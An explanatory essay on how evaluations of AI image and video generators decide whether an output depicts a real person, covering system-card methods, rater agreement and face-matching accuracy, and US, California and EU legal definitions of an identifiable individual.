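# Human face judgments as ground truth in evaluations of identity harm

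## Where does a human judgment of a face enter a safety evaluation?

Companies that sell image and video generators test how often the software depicts real people without their agreement, and academics and journalists run similar tests. These are identity-harm evaluations, meaning tests or counts whose result depends on whether an image, video or other output shows a particular real person. The harms include sexual images made from ordinary photographs, invented news pictures of politicians, and impersonation for fraud.

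To score such a test, somebody has to label every output as "shows this person" or "does not" and treat those labels as true, which makes them the reference standard, or ground truth. The labels often come from raters, people paid or asked to look at images, or from software whose makers checked it against raters' answers. People make many mistakes when judging strangers' faces, so the labels can be wrong, and so can the published figure calculated from them.

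### From one prompt to one percentage

In 2023 OpenAI was preparing to add DALL·E 3, an image generator, to ChatGPT. One of its test prompts asked for Kim Jong-un, the North Korean leader, on a beach in Hawaii in a floral shirt, playing the ukulele. The resulting picture appears in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the report on risks and tests that accompanied the product. In the launch version, a request of this kind met five steps on its way to a statistic:

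1. Text checks come first. ChatGPT may refuse the request, and a blocklist catches certain names. Nobody has looked at a face yet.
2. ChatGPT rewrites whatever it does not refuse and takes the name out. The ukulele prompt became a request for "a political leader" in the same setting. The early version of the model sometimes drew a recognizable public figure anyway, and could do so even from a phrase like "a famous pop-star".
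3. The model draws the picture, and an output classifier checks it for public figures. This is the first judgment of a face. OpenAI describes at length how it labeled training images for its classifier of sexual content, but gives no such account for this one.
4. Whatever gets through goes to the scorers. One classifier marks whether the image contains a face, GPT-4 with image input labels whose face it is, and human reviewers check the labeled faces.
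5. OpenAI divides the number of images labeled as public figures by a total.

Before these defenses were complete, OpenAI analyzed more than 100,000 requests from early users and found public figures in about 3,500 images, which it reports as less than 2.6%. It then ran two tests of 500 prompts each. One test used prompts that GPT-4 had written to request public figures. These appeared in 2.5% of the early version's images and none of the launch version's. The other test used prompts from early users that OpenAI had already found likely to produce public figures. The launch version produced a public figure in about 0.7% of these cases. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image component refused 29.0%, and the rest produced images without public figures.

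Those percentages represent few pictures. If 0.7% is a share of all 500 prompts, as the refusal rates appear to be, it represents three or four pictures. But OpenAI's description of the method defines the rate as a share of unrefused prompts. Refusals removed about 314 prompts, and three or four pictures are roughly 2% of the remaining 186 or so. If one reviewer changed one label, that result would move by about half a percentage point.

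OpenAI does not say how many reviewers there were, whether they knew the public figures by sight, whether they had reference photographs, or whether they had a rule for disagreements. The phrase "human review of the labeled faces" also leaves unclear which faces they saw. If they saw only the faces that GPT-4 had named, they could remove a false label but could not catch a face that GPT-4 had failed to name. The zero on the synthetic prompts would then mean only that no image both got past the filters and was recognized by GPT-4, and images of public figures that GPT-4 did not recognize could still have got through.

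### What later system cards disclose

OpenAI's later cards give less detail about how anyone judged identity. The *Sora System Card* (2024), for OpenAI's first public video generator, describes a filter for misuse of likeness (a depiction that people take to show a particular real person). The card includes no test of that filter, though it gives full counts for a classifier that detects children, which flagged 1,555 of 1,589 realistic images of children and wrongly flagged 323 of 1,050 fictitious ones.

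A few months later, with its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI stopped blocking images of adults solely because they were public figures and offered public figures an opt-out. The share of images containing a public figure therefore no longer measured failure. An "autograder", a program that scores outputs, now judged whether an image broke the rules.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) comes closest to a likeness result. For sexual content "With Use of Likeness", the safeguards blocked 98.40% of unsafe outputs and let 97.60% of benign ones through. OpenAI writes that outputs from thousands of adversarial prompts were "graded", but does not say who or what graded them, or whether "use of likeness" describes the request or the finished video. The two can differ because a model given a real person's name may draw somebody else.

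In 2026, automated grading replaced human judgment more visibly. For OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) on ChatGPT Images 2.0, a single automated grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus determined whether the image violated any policy. The grader marked 685 of 3,112 images as violations, and the filters caught 658 of those, or 96.1%. The card does not report likeness separately. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" into a category called "Other", along with religious satire and jailbreak attempts. For the main model, 1.64% of the prompts in that category produced a violating image that the filters would have missed. It is impossible to work out how many of those images showed a real person. OpenAI warns that automated policy labels "may contain errors".

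Google discloses even less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) includes human ratings of visual quality with error margins, but for safety it lists only the types of evaluation, with no likeness result and no mention of who or what judges identity. The same is true of Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers a video model released in May.

Outside testers fill a little of the gap. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, gave Google's Nano Banana Pro nine prompts involving public figures such as Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, and got images for all nine. Other services still block some requests involving public figures. *VisualErase* (2026), a research project on removing concepts from image models, reports that a GPT-based service's public-figure filter refused a photograph of Taylor Swift in September 2026, even though the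 request was to make her unidentifiable.

### Four kinds of evaluation

All of the tests above score filters that block real people's likenesses. The same kind of label also determines the results of tests of whether a model has memorized or unlearned a face, tests of tools that protect photographs from imitation, and counts of deepfakes in circulation.

A generator has memorized an identity if it can draw a person's face from their name alone. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) collected the names and photographs of 1,269 public figures, from the very famous to the obscure, and had four models draw each name four times. They compared the drawings with the photographs using ArcFace, face recognition software that turns a face into a list of numbers, and measured how close the two lists were (the embedding similarity). For 100 of the people, crowdworkers then rated the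 resemblance on a five-point scale, with nine ratings per pair.

In unlearning tests, researchers alter a model so that it can no longer depict certain people, then check whether it still does. *UnHype* (2026) erased 100 public figures from one model while trying to keep another 100. *FADE* (2026) erased 30 identities from a video model and tried to keep 10. In FADE's test, software recognized the erased people 6.4% of the time after the erasure. It recognized the kept people 86.1% of the time, down from 90.8% in the unaltered model.

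Both studies used the GIPHY Celebrity Detector to judge faces. GIPHY (2019), the animated-image library, built it to tag clips for its search engine, taking more than 2,300 names from its users' most popular searches. The company validated it partly on crowdsourced labels for almost 1,000 celebrities, where it was right 98% of the time if it answered for only 75% of the material. Human judgment entered through those labels, several years before the studies' results. The studies instead use the detector to certify that a synthetic face no longer resembles a celebrity. Tests of filters use it too. *ReVision* (2026), a tool that repaints protected likenesses after generation, counts as successful when the detector's confidence in the targeted celebrity falls to 0.00. Some researchers have moved to general-purpose models. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) used a vision-language model to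 rate resemblance to the erased celebrity from 0 to 4.

Photo-protection tools add a faint pattern to a picture before its owner posts it, so that a generator given the picture fails to reproduce the face. *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023) tested one such tool on photos of 50 people. Software measured how often it failed to find a face in the generated images and how closely any face it found matched the real person's. Forty participants also looked at sets of six images and counted those with the correct identity. Protection cut the average count from 3.70 to 1.16. The average number of good-quality images fell further, from 4.72 to 0.42, so participants must have accepted the identity in some images whose quality they rejected. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) keeps this design and averages the scores of three face recognition programs. With one common generator, its protection lowered similarity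 from 0.582 to 0.126, and a user study and a GPT-based judge gave results in the same direction.

Someone counting deepfakes starts with images that other people have already made and has to decide whether each one is synthetic, whether it is sexual or deceptive, and whether it shows a real person. The totals can be very imprecise. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that Canada's Privacy Commissioner cited news estimates of about 1.8 million sexualized images from xAI's chatbot Grok but declined to determine an exact volume. When Reuters tested Grok, nine reporters submitted photographs of themselves and one another, and Grok sexualized them in 45 of 55 attempts. The reporters knew who was in each photograph they submitted, whereas someone counting images found online usually has no such record.

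### Three questions that look like one

A rater can interpret the question "Does this image show her?" in at least three ways, and being good at answering it in one sense does not make the rater good at answering it in the others.

- Do two images show the same person? This is face matching. The viewer sees both images together and needs neither a memory nor a name. ArcFace does the software version of this task.
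- Who is this? Here the viewer must already know the face. The GIPHY detector names people from a fixed list. A labeling rule in *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, also points this way: a celebrity face must be "recognizable enough to be attributed to a specific person".
- Is the image real or synthetic? A watermark or a file's embedded record of origin can help here, and neither identifies the person shown.

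Evaluators make mistakes when they treat the answer to one question as the answer to another. If a rater cannot name the woman in a fake nude, that shows only that he doesn't know her, and her colleagues might recognize her immediately. The DALL·E 3 evaluation asked for names, which is defensible for public figures but would miss almost every private person. Whether an image is authentic is also a separate question from whom it depicts. Google's watermark detector helped show that a hoax photograph of a hospitalized senator was synthetic, a case that *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* also mentions, but the picture still depicted the senator.

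### Measuring a rater

In a hypothetical case, a photographer has 100 pictures of one woman and 100 of other women who look like her, with records of who is in each. Two raters, A and B, who know none of these women, compare every picture with a passport photograph of the first woman and answer "her" or "not her".

| Who is in the picture | Both say "her" | Only A says "her" | Only B says "her" | Both say "not her" | Total |
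|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 68 | 2 | 2 | 28 | 100 |
| Someone else | 18 | 2 | 2 | 78 | 100 |

Sensitivity, which engineers call recall when they evaluate a filter, is the share of true cases that a rater accepts. Rater A accepts 68 + 2 of the 100 pictures of the woman, so her sensitivity is 70%. Specificity is the share of false cases that a rater rejects. Rater A rejects 78 + 2 of the 100 other pictures, so her specificity is 80%. Rater B has the same scores.

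Both numbers depend on the response criterion, which is how much resemblance a rater demands before saying "her". If A becomes stricter, she says "her" less often in both rows. Her sensitivity falls and her specificity rises, though she is no better at telling faces apart. Software has a criterion too, which its makers can set. OpenAI's 2025 classifier labels photorealistic people as adults or children, and OpenAI tuned it to label doubtful cases "child". It correctly labeled 97% of the children and 77.6% of the adults, which may well be the right tradeoff for child safety. A likeness evaluation involves the same kind of choice, and if the instructions don't set a criterion, each rater has to choose one.

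Rater agreement is the share of pictures on which raters give the same answer. A and B agree on 68 + 28 + 18 + 78 = 192 of 200 pictures, or 96%. Because two people would agree on some pictures by chance, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Each rater says "her" to 90 of the 200 pictures, so chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505, and κ = (0.96 − 0.505) / 0.495, or about 0.92, which is excellent by the usual conventions.

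Yet each rater is wrong about 50 of the 200 pictures, and on 46 of them both are wrong, because an unflattering angle or a changed hairstyle misleads them in the same way. Discussing their disagreements would settle the eight pictures on which they differ but leave the 46 shared errors in place. Nobody would know about those errors without the photographer's records, because agreement is calculated by comparing the raters' answers with each other, not with the correct answers.

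Evaluators nevertheless build reference standards this way. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), a study of safety labels rather than identity, two annotators sorted 400 generated images into safe and unsafe with a kappa of 0.786 and resolved their differences by discussion. Their final labels became the "gold standard" for choosing among three automated classifiers, and the chosen classifier matched them on 89.2% of images. The ten judgments per image behind the ChatGPT Images 2.0 figures are a purer case, since all ten came from the same grader. Repeating the judgment reduces the effect of the grader's random errors but not its consistent ones. OpenAI calculated the 96.1% catch rate only over images that the grader had marked as violations, so violations that the grader regularly misses are in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

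## What would make "this image shows that person" true?

A photograph shows a particular woman if she was the person in front of the camera, and raters can be wrong about whether she was. The answer does not depend on resemblance, so a blurred photograph of her is still a photograph of her, while a sharp one of her identical twin is not.

Nobody posed for a face that a model generates from scratch, so if two raters disagree about whether it shows a certain actor, no fact about who was photographed can settle it. Edited photographs fall in between. An app that undresses a woman in a holiday snapshot starts from a real picture of her, but it invents the body and may redraw the face. The evaluator therefore has to decide what the label means before anyone can apply it correctly. Calling the picture a "likeness" does not settle this, because people may see the same picture differently.

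### What could count as the truth

The closest substitute for the camera is whatever went into the generator. On this view, a picture shows a woman if its maker meant her, typed her name or uploaded her photograph. Testers who write their own prompts can know this for certain without anyone looking at a face. The standard also fits the wrong people commit with these tools, since a man who uploads a colleague's photograph to a nudifying app has targeted her however badly the picture turns out. But it describes the request rather than the output, so if a model draws an invented face for a name it never learned, an evaluator who goes by intention must still count that face as a likeness. Intention and source can also conflict, as when the man uploads the wrong woman's photograph by mistake.

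Measured similarity applies to the output itself. Face recognition software gives the same two images the same score each time, in any laboratory, and can score thousands of pairs. Scores also allow for degrees, which suits generated faces because many resemble a person only partly. But someone still has to choose the score at which resemblance counts as identity. For real photographs, engineers can use records of who was photographed to check how well a threshold separates pairs showing one person from pairs showing two. Generated faces have no equivalent records, so engineers must borrow the threshold from real photographs or fit it to people's judgments of whom the faces show.

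An evaluator can instead show strangers the output next to reference photographs and accept the majority's answer. Strangers have no stake in the result, and another evaluator can repeat the test with a similar panel. They also represent the audience of some fakes well. For example, someone deceived by a dating profile that uses a real man's face has usually never met him.

A sexual image of a private person does most of its harm when her family, friends and coworkers recognize her, which is a good reason to ask them whether the image shows her. They also know her hair, her build and the way she holds her head, and people match familiar faces much more reliably than unfamiliar ones. But the evaluator has to find these people, and showing them a fake nude of her repeats the harm.

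The woman herself could also decide. Her privacy is at stake, and she may recognize a mole, a dress or the snapshot that the maker started from. She can answer even if nobody else who knows her sees the picture. But she may be mistaken, particularly if she already fears that someone is targeting her, and an actor with a claim for damages has a reason to see himself in an ambiguous face. This approach is also circular, because the evaluator must already suspect whom a picture shows to know whom to ask.

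### A private woman and an actor's double

Two hypothetical cases show how these standards differ. In the first, a man uploads a holiday photograph of a colleague to a nudifying app. The app redraws her face and gets the jaw and eyes slightly wrong. Her colleagues recognize her immediately, but most strangers who compare the result with her passport photograph say it shows somebody else.

In the second case, a user asks for "a tired detective in the rain" without naming anyone or uploading anything. The detective in the image looks very much like a well-known film actor. Fans immediately identify him as the actor, but the actor's brother, who has known his face for forty years, says it is not him.

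| Standard | Does the first picture show the woman? | Does the second picture show the actor? |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's intention or source photo | Yes | No |
| Measured similarity | No, the score is just under the threshold | Yes |
| Strangers with reference photographs | No | Yes |
| People who know the face | Yes | Fans say yes, his brother says no |
| The person's own view | Yes | He says yes |

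If the aim is to find people whom somebody has targeted, similarity scores and strangers' judgments give the wrong answer in both cases. If the aim is to keep audiences from being misled, the detective's resemblance to the actor matters even if it was unintended, because an advertisement with that detective in it would still mislead the actor's fans. The right standard therefore depends on the harm under study, and an evaluation that covers several harms may need more than one.

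The second case is also less clear than the table suggests, because "accidental" describes only the user. The model may have learned the actor's face from thousands of pictures and reproduced it unprompted, much as the early DALL·E 3 could draw a recognizable public figure when the prompt said only "a famous pop-star". In that case the actor's photographs contributed to the picture, so the source standard arguably gives a yes. It gives a no if the resemblance is chance. The two pictures could be identical pixel for pixel, so people could not tell which case applied by looking at them.

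### US federal law

Legislators have had to make the same choice, and many of their definitions combine a test of identity (whether the image shows a particular person) with a test of apparent authenticity (whether somebody would take it for a real photograph).

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain nonconsensual intimate images, real or fake, of an "identifiable individual". The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. An identifiable individual is someone who appears "in whole or in part" in the image and whose "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic", such as a birthmark, is visible. The Act doesn't specify who must be able to identify the person, which could be a stranger, a colleague or the alleged victim. The word "appears" is also borrowed from descriptions of camera images, and if a picture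 is wholly generated, the two sides would dispute whether the person appears in it.

Congress did specify who judges authenticity. A fake counts as a "digital forgery" only if, when "viewed as a whole by a reasonable person", it is "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". The reasonable person is a legal fiction, an ordinary, sensible member of the public whose reaction a judge or jury has to imagine. Such a person can say whether a picture looks like a photograph, but the words "of the individual" make the task harder, because someone who has never seen the individual cannot say whether it looks like a photograph of them. The wording seems to permit a court either to give the imagined viewer a reference photograph, which would turn the test into face matching, or to treat identity as already settled and ask only about realism.

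The woman in the first case has a good argument under this Act, since her colleagues could testify that they recognized her. A sexual picture of the actor's double would be harder to prosecute. Congress did not define "knowingly", and a publisher who had never heard of the actor would argue that he did not know the picture showed anybody.

C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims, says in *Everything you need to know about the Take It Down Act* that if someone puts one woman's face on another woman's body, it is unclear whether the Act protects both women. An evaluator who labels faces would count only one victim in that image.

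The Act also contains a removal procedure, which relies mainly on the depicted person's own view. She or her representative sends the platform a signed request that locates the image, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down. Congress did not require her to prove resemblance, and it shielded platforms from liability for good-faith removals even if the image later turns out to be lawful. Platforms therefore have little reason to dispute whose face it is.

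The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal rule in 2026. Newsroom America reported in May that the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, gives instructions for people whose requests have gone unanswered. A tally of removals under this procedure would measure how many people saw themselves in an image and complained, not how many images a panel of raters would recognize.

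At the state level, Minnesota banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban. The technology writer Mike Masnick (2026) argues in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* that the ban is far too broad. California's laws are more useful on the question of identity because its judges and legislators have addressed whose recognition counts.

### The "naked eye" and the "someone" in California

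California's *Civil Code section 3344* lets people sue over the commercial use of their name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness without consent. A person is "readily identifiable" in a photograph if a viewer using only "the naked eye" could reasonably conclude that it shows the complainant. This is a form of face matching, with the complainant in place of a second photograph. The test concerns only identity, so the viewer doesn't have to believe that the picture is authentic.

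The California Court of Appeal confirmed in *KNB Enterprises v. Matthews* (2000) that the statute covers people who are not celebrities. Damages start at $750, even for someone who can prove no loss. The woman in the first case could still lose, because her colleague has not used the picture to sell anything and because most of the strangers who compared it with her passport photograph said it did not show her.

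The naked-eye test applies to a "photograph", which the statute defines as a photographic reproduction, videotape or live television transmission of a person. A face generated from scratch fits better under "likeness", which section 3344 leaves undefined. In 2026 legislators took up SB 1111, a bill to fill that gap. It would extend "likeness" to digital replicas, meaning highly realistic computer-generated representations, according to a summary on the bill-tracking service LegiPlex. A committee approved it 9–0 on June 30 and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. Under an earlier amendment already in effect, a person whom a court orders to remove a likeness normally has two business days to comply.

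Section 3344 covers only knowing use, which would be a problem for the actor. An advertiser who bought the detective picture in good faith could say that he did not know whom it resembled, though that defense would weaken once the actor's lawyer had written to him. The law on voices offers a parallel. The Digital Media Law Project's *California Right of Publicity Law* explains that "voice" in the statute means a person's actual voice and excludes imitations, which the state's separate common law right might cover. Whether a generated face is more like the actual voice or the imitation is the same question that the table left unsettled, and it is still open.

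The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Johnson* (2015) contains the most direct discussion of viewers. Mylyn Johnson secretly filmed up women's skirts in shops and stations, and the law against this protected only an "identifiable person". In five of the counts, the video did not show the victim's face. The prosecutor told the jury that an identifiable person was simply a human being, as opposed to a doll. The defense replied that the video itself had to contain something that could reveal who she was.

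The judges rejected both readings and asked, "identifiable by whom, and identifiable from what?" They answered that anyone could make the identification, including an acquaintance, a police officer, an eyewitness or the victim herself, as long as it was reasonably probable that the person could recognize the victim. The identification could draw on all the evidence, including evidence outside the video. One woman, Francisca M., recognized herself in court from the first seconds of a recording that never showed her face. Police found another through her daughter's school uniform. They never learned who several other women were, despite having clear footage of their faces. The judges still reversed the five convictions because the jury had not received a proper definition.

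California has since written this answer into its Penal Code. The current text, reproduced in WomensLaw's *647 disorderly conduct*, defines "identifiable" to mean that "someone, including the victim, could identify or recognize the victim". In 2024, legislators extended a related offense, distributing private sexual images, to cover fakes. The California Legislature's *SB926* requires both that the image depict an identifiable person and that a reasonable person would believe it is authentic.

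The California Senate Committee on Public Safety has noted that no court has decided whether a distributor's statement about who is in a picture can make that person identifiable. This matters for labeling because fake nudes often circulate with a name attached. Raters who see only the image are answering a different question from raters who see the whole post, and evaluators seldom specify which question they asked.

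### The EU's two standards

Under Article 3(60) of the EU's AI Act, an image, video or recording made or altered with AI is a deepfake if it meets two conditions. It must resemble "existing persons" (or things, places or events), and it must be likely to appear to somebody, falsely, to be "authentic or truthful". The first condition is barely an identity test, because the European Commission, in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), reads "existing" to include people who "can plausibly exist". A realistic synthetic influencer who resembles nobody in particular is therefore a deepfake if viewers may take her for real.

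That is a broad reading of the word "existing", and courts may not accept it. The Commission reasons that invented people can deceive an audience as well as real ones can. The test is then mainly whether the content appears authentic. The Commission says companies and others who use AI professionally must consider the audience they can reasonably foresee, not a hypothetical average person. If that audience includes children or elderly people who are more easily deceived, misleading them alone may be enough to meet the test. Whether the maker intended to deceive is irrelevant.

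Both hypothetical pictures could be deepfakes in this sense if someone published them professionally, no matter whom they showed. A tally of deepfakes by this definition would include pictures of people who do not exist, so nobody could compare it with a tally of victims under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The definition also excludes some recognizable images, such as a cartoon that viewers instantly identify as a particular politician but would not mistake for a record of events.

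In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) brought identity back into the AI Act by banning AI systems that produce realistic intimate material of an "identifiable natural person" without that person's explicit consent. Companies had until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. The ban applies to a provider only if such material is the system's purpose, or is a foreseeable and reproducible result that the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent. Users break the rule only if they set out to make such material, so a user who accidentally produced an actor's double would not break it.

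Like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the ban does not specify who has to be able to identify the person. An explanatory passage adds that a depiction can be realistic regardless of whether it "fully corresponds to the actual voice or appearance" of the person depicted. This helps the woman whose jaw came out wrong. It also means that a low similarity score cannot by itself clear a picture. The source photograph, the caption or somebody's recognition then has to establish that she is the one depicted.

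EU legislators consider a provider's safeguards adequate under this ban if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such material. To demonstrate that, a provider has to test its system and count the outputs that show identifiable people. This count requires a rule for who is identifiable, which legislators have left the provider to choose.

### Harm that no stranger sees

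A critic could object that any rule based on strangers' recognition misses the people who most need protection. Johnson invaded the privacy of several women whose faces his videos never showed and whom the police could not name. The woman in the first case still has to face her colleagues on Monday, even if a panel of raters in another country saw somebody else. A woman may also feel violated when she discovers that someone made a sexual picture from her photograph, even if the result looks like nobody she knows. The California Court of Appeal accepted much of this argument when it included the victim among the possible viewers. It also conceded that some offensive acts would go unpunished because some recordings show nothing that anyone could recognize.

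The objection is right about harm, but it does not provide a way to measure it. The standard "someone could recognize her" works in a courtroom, where a jury considers one picture and all the evidence around it. An evaluator who uses it to label images can never confirm that an image does not show the woman, because even if ten colleagues fail to recognize her, an eleventh might succeed. Without confirmed negatives, the evaluator cannot calculate specificity, and a filter that blocked every picture of a woman would look perfect because its false positives could not be counted.

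A measurable standard therefore has to name its viewer and state what the viewer gets to see. The viewer could be the woman herself, or three people who have worked with her for a year and see the image without its caption. The only standard that needs no viewer is whose photograph went into the system. It also covers the woman whose picture came out looking like nobody, but it does not measure whom the output resembles. Naming the viewer does not deny the harms that this viewer would miss. Another evaluator can check the claim "Strangers with one reference photograph recognized nobody in 500 images", and no one would take it to mean that her colleagues would recognize nobody either. "None of the 500 images showed a real person" does seem to imply that, even when the same strangers supplied the labels.

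## How well do people match faces they do not know?

Raters who do not know the person pictured are the easiest to recruit, and psychologists have measured how accurately they match faces. The researchers know who is in each photograph, so they can mark every answer right or wrong. Average accuracy on the standard tests ranges from about 66% to 90%, while guessing would give 50%.

### The standard tests

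The Glasgow Face Matching Test gives participants nearly ideal conditions. Its makers photographed volunteers from the front, in even light and with neutral expressions. They took both pictures of each person minutes apart with different cameras, so hair, weight and age did not change between them. The short version takes about five minutes and has 40 pairs, half showing the same person and half showing two different people. Students at the University of Aberdeen averaged 82% on it in *Individual differences in face identity processing* (McCaffery, Robertson and colleagues, 2018). The full version has 168 pairs and is easier. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early sample of 300 people averaged 89.9% on it.

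White, Guilbert and colleagues (2022), in *GFMT2*, used the same collection of photographs to make a harder version of the original test, with varied head angle, pose, expression and distance from the camera. In the short forms, each person appears in only one pair, because participants in the original test could have become familiar with repeated faces. *Face matching and metacognition* cites an average score of 74.5% from earlier work for one 40-pair form.

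Accuracy drops further when months separate the photographs. In *The Kent Face Matching Test*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) paired each volunteer's laboratory portrait with their student ID photograph, which was at least three months older and could show any pose or expression. For the different-person pairs, they picked people with similar hair color, face shape and eyebrows. Sixty students averaged 66% on both the same-person and different-person pairs, and individual scores ranged from 40% to 88%. The same students averaged 80% on the short Glasgow test, with a range of 55% to 100%, and only three of them found it harder than the Kent test. On some Kent pairs, most participants answered incorrectly, so a majority vote would have mislabeled those pairs.

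The Models Face Matching Test uses highly varied photographs of male models, with similar-looking men in the different-person pairs. Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting morphed passport photos*, gave 60 pairs from the test to 80 people at a public workshop. Mean accuracy was 73%, and individual scores ranged from 40% to 97%, where guessing would average 50%.

Evaluators often take their reference photographs from the web. *A criterion-placement theory of face matching*, by Baker, Mondloch and colleagues, reports a test that used photographs drawn partly from social media and image searches. The two pictures of each person were taken on different days. The 249 participants were students and paid volunteers from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. They correctly judged 68% of the same-person pairs and 66% of the different-person pairs.

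### Passport officers

Most of these participants had never practiced the task. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested people who compare faces for a living. Thirty officers at the Sydney Passport Office took part at their desks on a normal working day, with 34 students acting as applicants. Each student handed an officer a card with a code, which the officer typed into a laptop to bring up a photograph of either the student or somebody else. The officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photograph showed the student. The students could not see the screen and did not know which photograph would appear, so their behavior could not give the answer away.

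The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. Each officer judged 13 or 14 fraudulent photographs on average, so the 14% represents about 57 mistakes in 400 decisions. Conditions favored the officers, because the photographs were only a few days old and the experimenters had to choose each "fraudulent" face from a pool of 17 students of the same sex. A real impostor can look for someone who resembles him more closely or change his appearance to match the photograph in the document.

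Officers with more experience were not measurably more accurate. The officers in the study had spent more than eight and a half years in the job on average, and some had spent over twenty. The correlation between length of service and accuracy was −0.24, which would mean that longer-serving officers did slightly worse, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With only 27 officers, the analysis could have missed a small benefit from experience. White and colleagues found no benefit in two more tests either.

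Two years later, the researchers collected new photographs of 21 of the same students. Officers and a group of untrained students compared each one with an older photograph, either from the first experiment or from a current official ID. The two groups together accepted 70.9% of the same-person pairs and rejected 89.4% of the different-person pairs. The officers took much longer to answer than the students but were more accurate in only one of the four conditions, same-person pairs with an official ID photograph. On the short Glasgow test, officers averaged 79.2%, compared with a norm of 81.3%.

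Nearly all the officers had taken a short course that taught them to compare faces feature by feature. White and colleagues suspect that neither the course nor years of practice helped because officers rarely find out whether a decision was correct. Image raters are in the same position unless the evaluator mixes in pictures with known answers and tells them how they did. Accuracy varied much more between individuals than between officers and students, with some people making no errors on a test and others scoring below 70%. White and colleagues therefore recommend hiring for ability. Super-recognizers, people with exceptionally high natural ability, are used for the same reason.

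### Two kinds of error

A single accuracy score does not show which mistakes a rater makes. Suppose rater C accepts 90% of same-person pairs and 40% of different-person pairs as matches, while rater D accepts 60% and 10%, respectively. On a test with equal numbers of each type of pair, both score 75%. In a test of a likeness filter, C would report many false likenesses, and D would miss 40% of the real ones.

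Psychologists use two formulas to separate a rater's ability from her response criterion. H is the share of same-person pairs that she accepts as matches, and F is the share of different-person pairs that she accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The measure d′ ("d-prime") shows how well a rater tells the two kinds of pair apart, and c shows her criterion, which is positive if she is strict and negative if she is lenient. Rater C has a d′ of 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53 and a c of −0.51, so she is lenient. Rater D is equally able, with the same d′, but she is strict, with a c of +0.51.

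People's accuracy when two photographs show the same person is often unrelated to their accuracy when the photographs show different people. Robertson and colleagues found a correlation of −0.18 between the two scores on the Models test, which was not statistically significant. In two groups of 249 and 299 people, Baker and colleagues found correlations of −0.05 and −0.15 on the Glasgow test, −0.29 on the test with web photographs and −0.42 on the Kent test. Many researchers have concluded from such results that people use different mental processes for the two decisions.

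Baker and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. If people differ in their criteria, the more lenient ones do better on same-person pairs and worse on different-person pairs, which can cancel out or reverse the effect of ability. When the researchers statistically removed the effect of the criterion, all four correlations became positive, between 0.28 and 0.61.

Part of that change occurs because Baker and colleagues calculated the criterion largely from the same answers as the accuracy scores, and subtracting it from both scores tends to leave what the scores have in common. When they used criteria from a session a week later, the correlations were only 0.18 and 0.12, and the second was not statistically significant. They attribute the drop to extra measurement noise. Better evidence for their theory is that people who used a lenient criterion on the Glasgow pairs also tended to use one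 on the web photographs (a correlation of 0.59) and the Kent pairs (0.55).

Raters may also see different amounts of resemblance in the same two faces. Fysh and Bindemann (2022), in *Understanding face matching*, had 71 students judge whether each of 60 pairs showed the same person and then rate how similar the faces looked. Students did best on same-person pairs that looked alike and on different-person pairs that did not. But they rated the same pair of photographs as less similar when they wrongly took one person for two than when they judged the pair correctly. An evaluator's instructions can set a common criterion, but they are less likely to make two people see the same resemblance.

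### The same rater on another day

In *Who can recognize unfamiliar faces?*, Bindemann, Avetisyan and Rakow (2012) tested people repeatedly over several days. Participants often gave different answers about the same faces on different days. When the faces were new each day, some people who made no mistakes on one day made many on another, although a few were accurate throughout.

Group averages can hide changes in individual scores. Thirty of the students who took the Kent test repeated it about a week later, and their average went from 66% to 67%. The correlation between a student's two scores was only 0.67, so the first score accounted for about 45% of the variation in the second. The second Glasgow test is somewhat more stable, with a correlation of 0.774 over a week, according to UNSW Sydney and University of York's *GLASGOW FACE MATCHING TEST 2 (GFMT2)*. *Face Memory and Face Matching*,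 an online study of 72 people, found mostly unsatisfactory reliability for the short form of the original Glasgow test. An evaluator who selects raters based on one short test will therefore admit some who scored better than they usually would.

### Haste, long sessions and rare events

Raters who earn a fixed sum per image have a reason to hurry. In research that Fysh and Bindemann reviewed in 2022, time pressure, lack of sleep and long sessions mainly harmed accuracy on different-person pairs, so hurried or tired people wrongly accepted more pairs as the same person. The evidence on time is mixed, though, since Merino and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw each pair for two seconds did about as well as people with no limit. Even without a limit, students took only about five seconds per pair on the Kent test.

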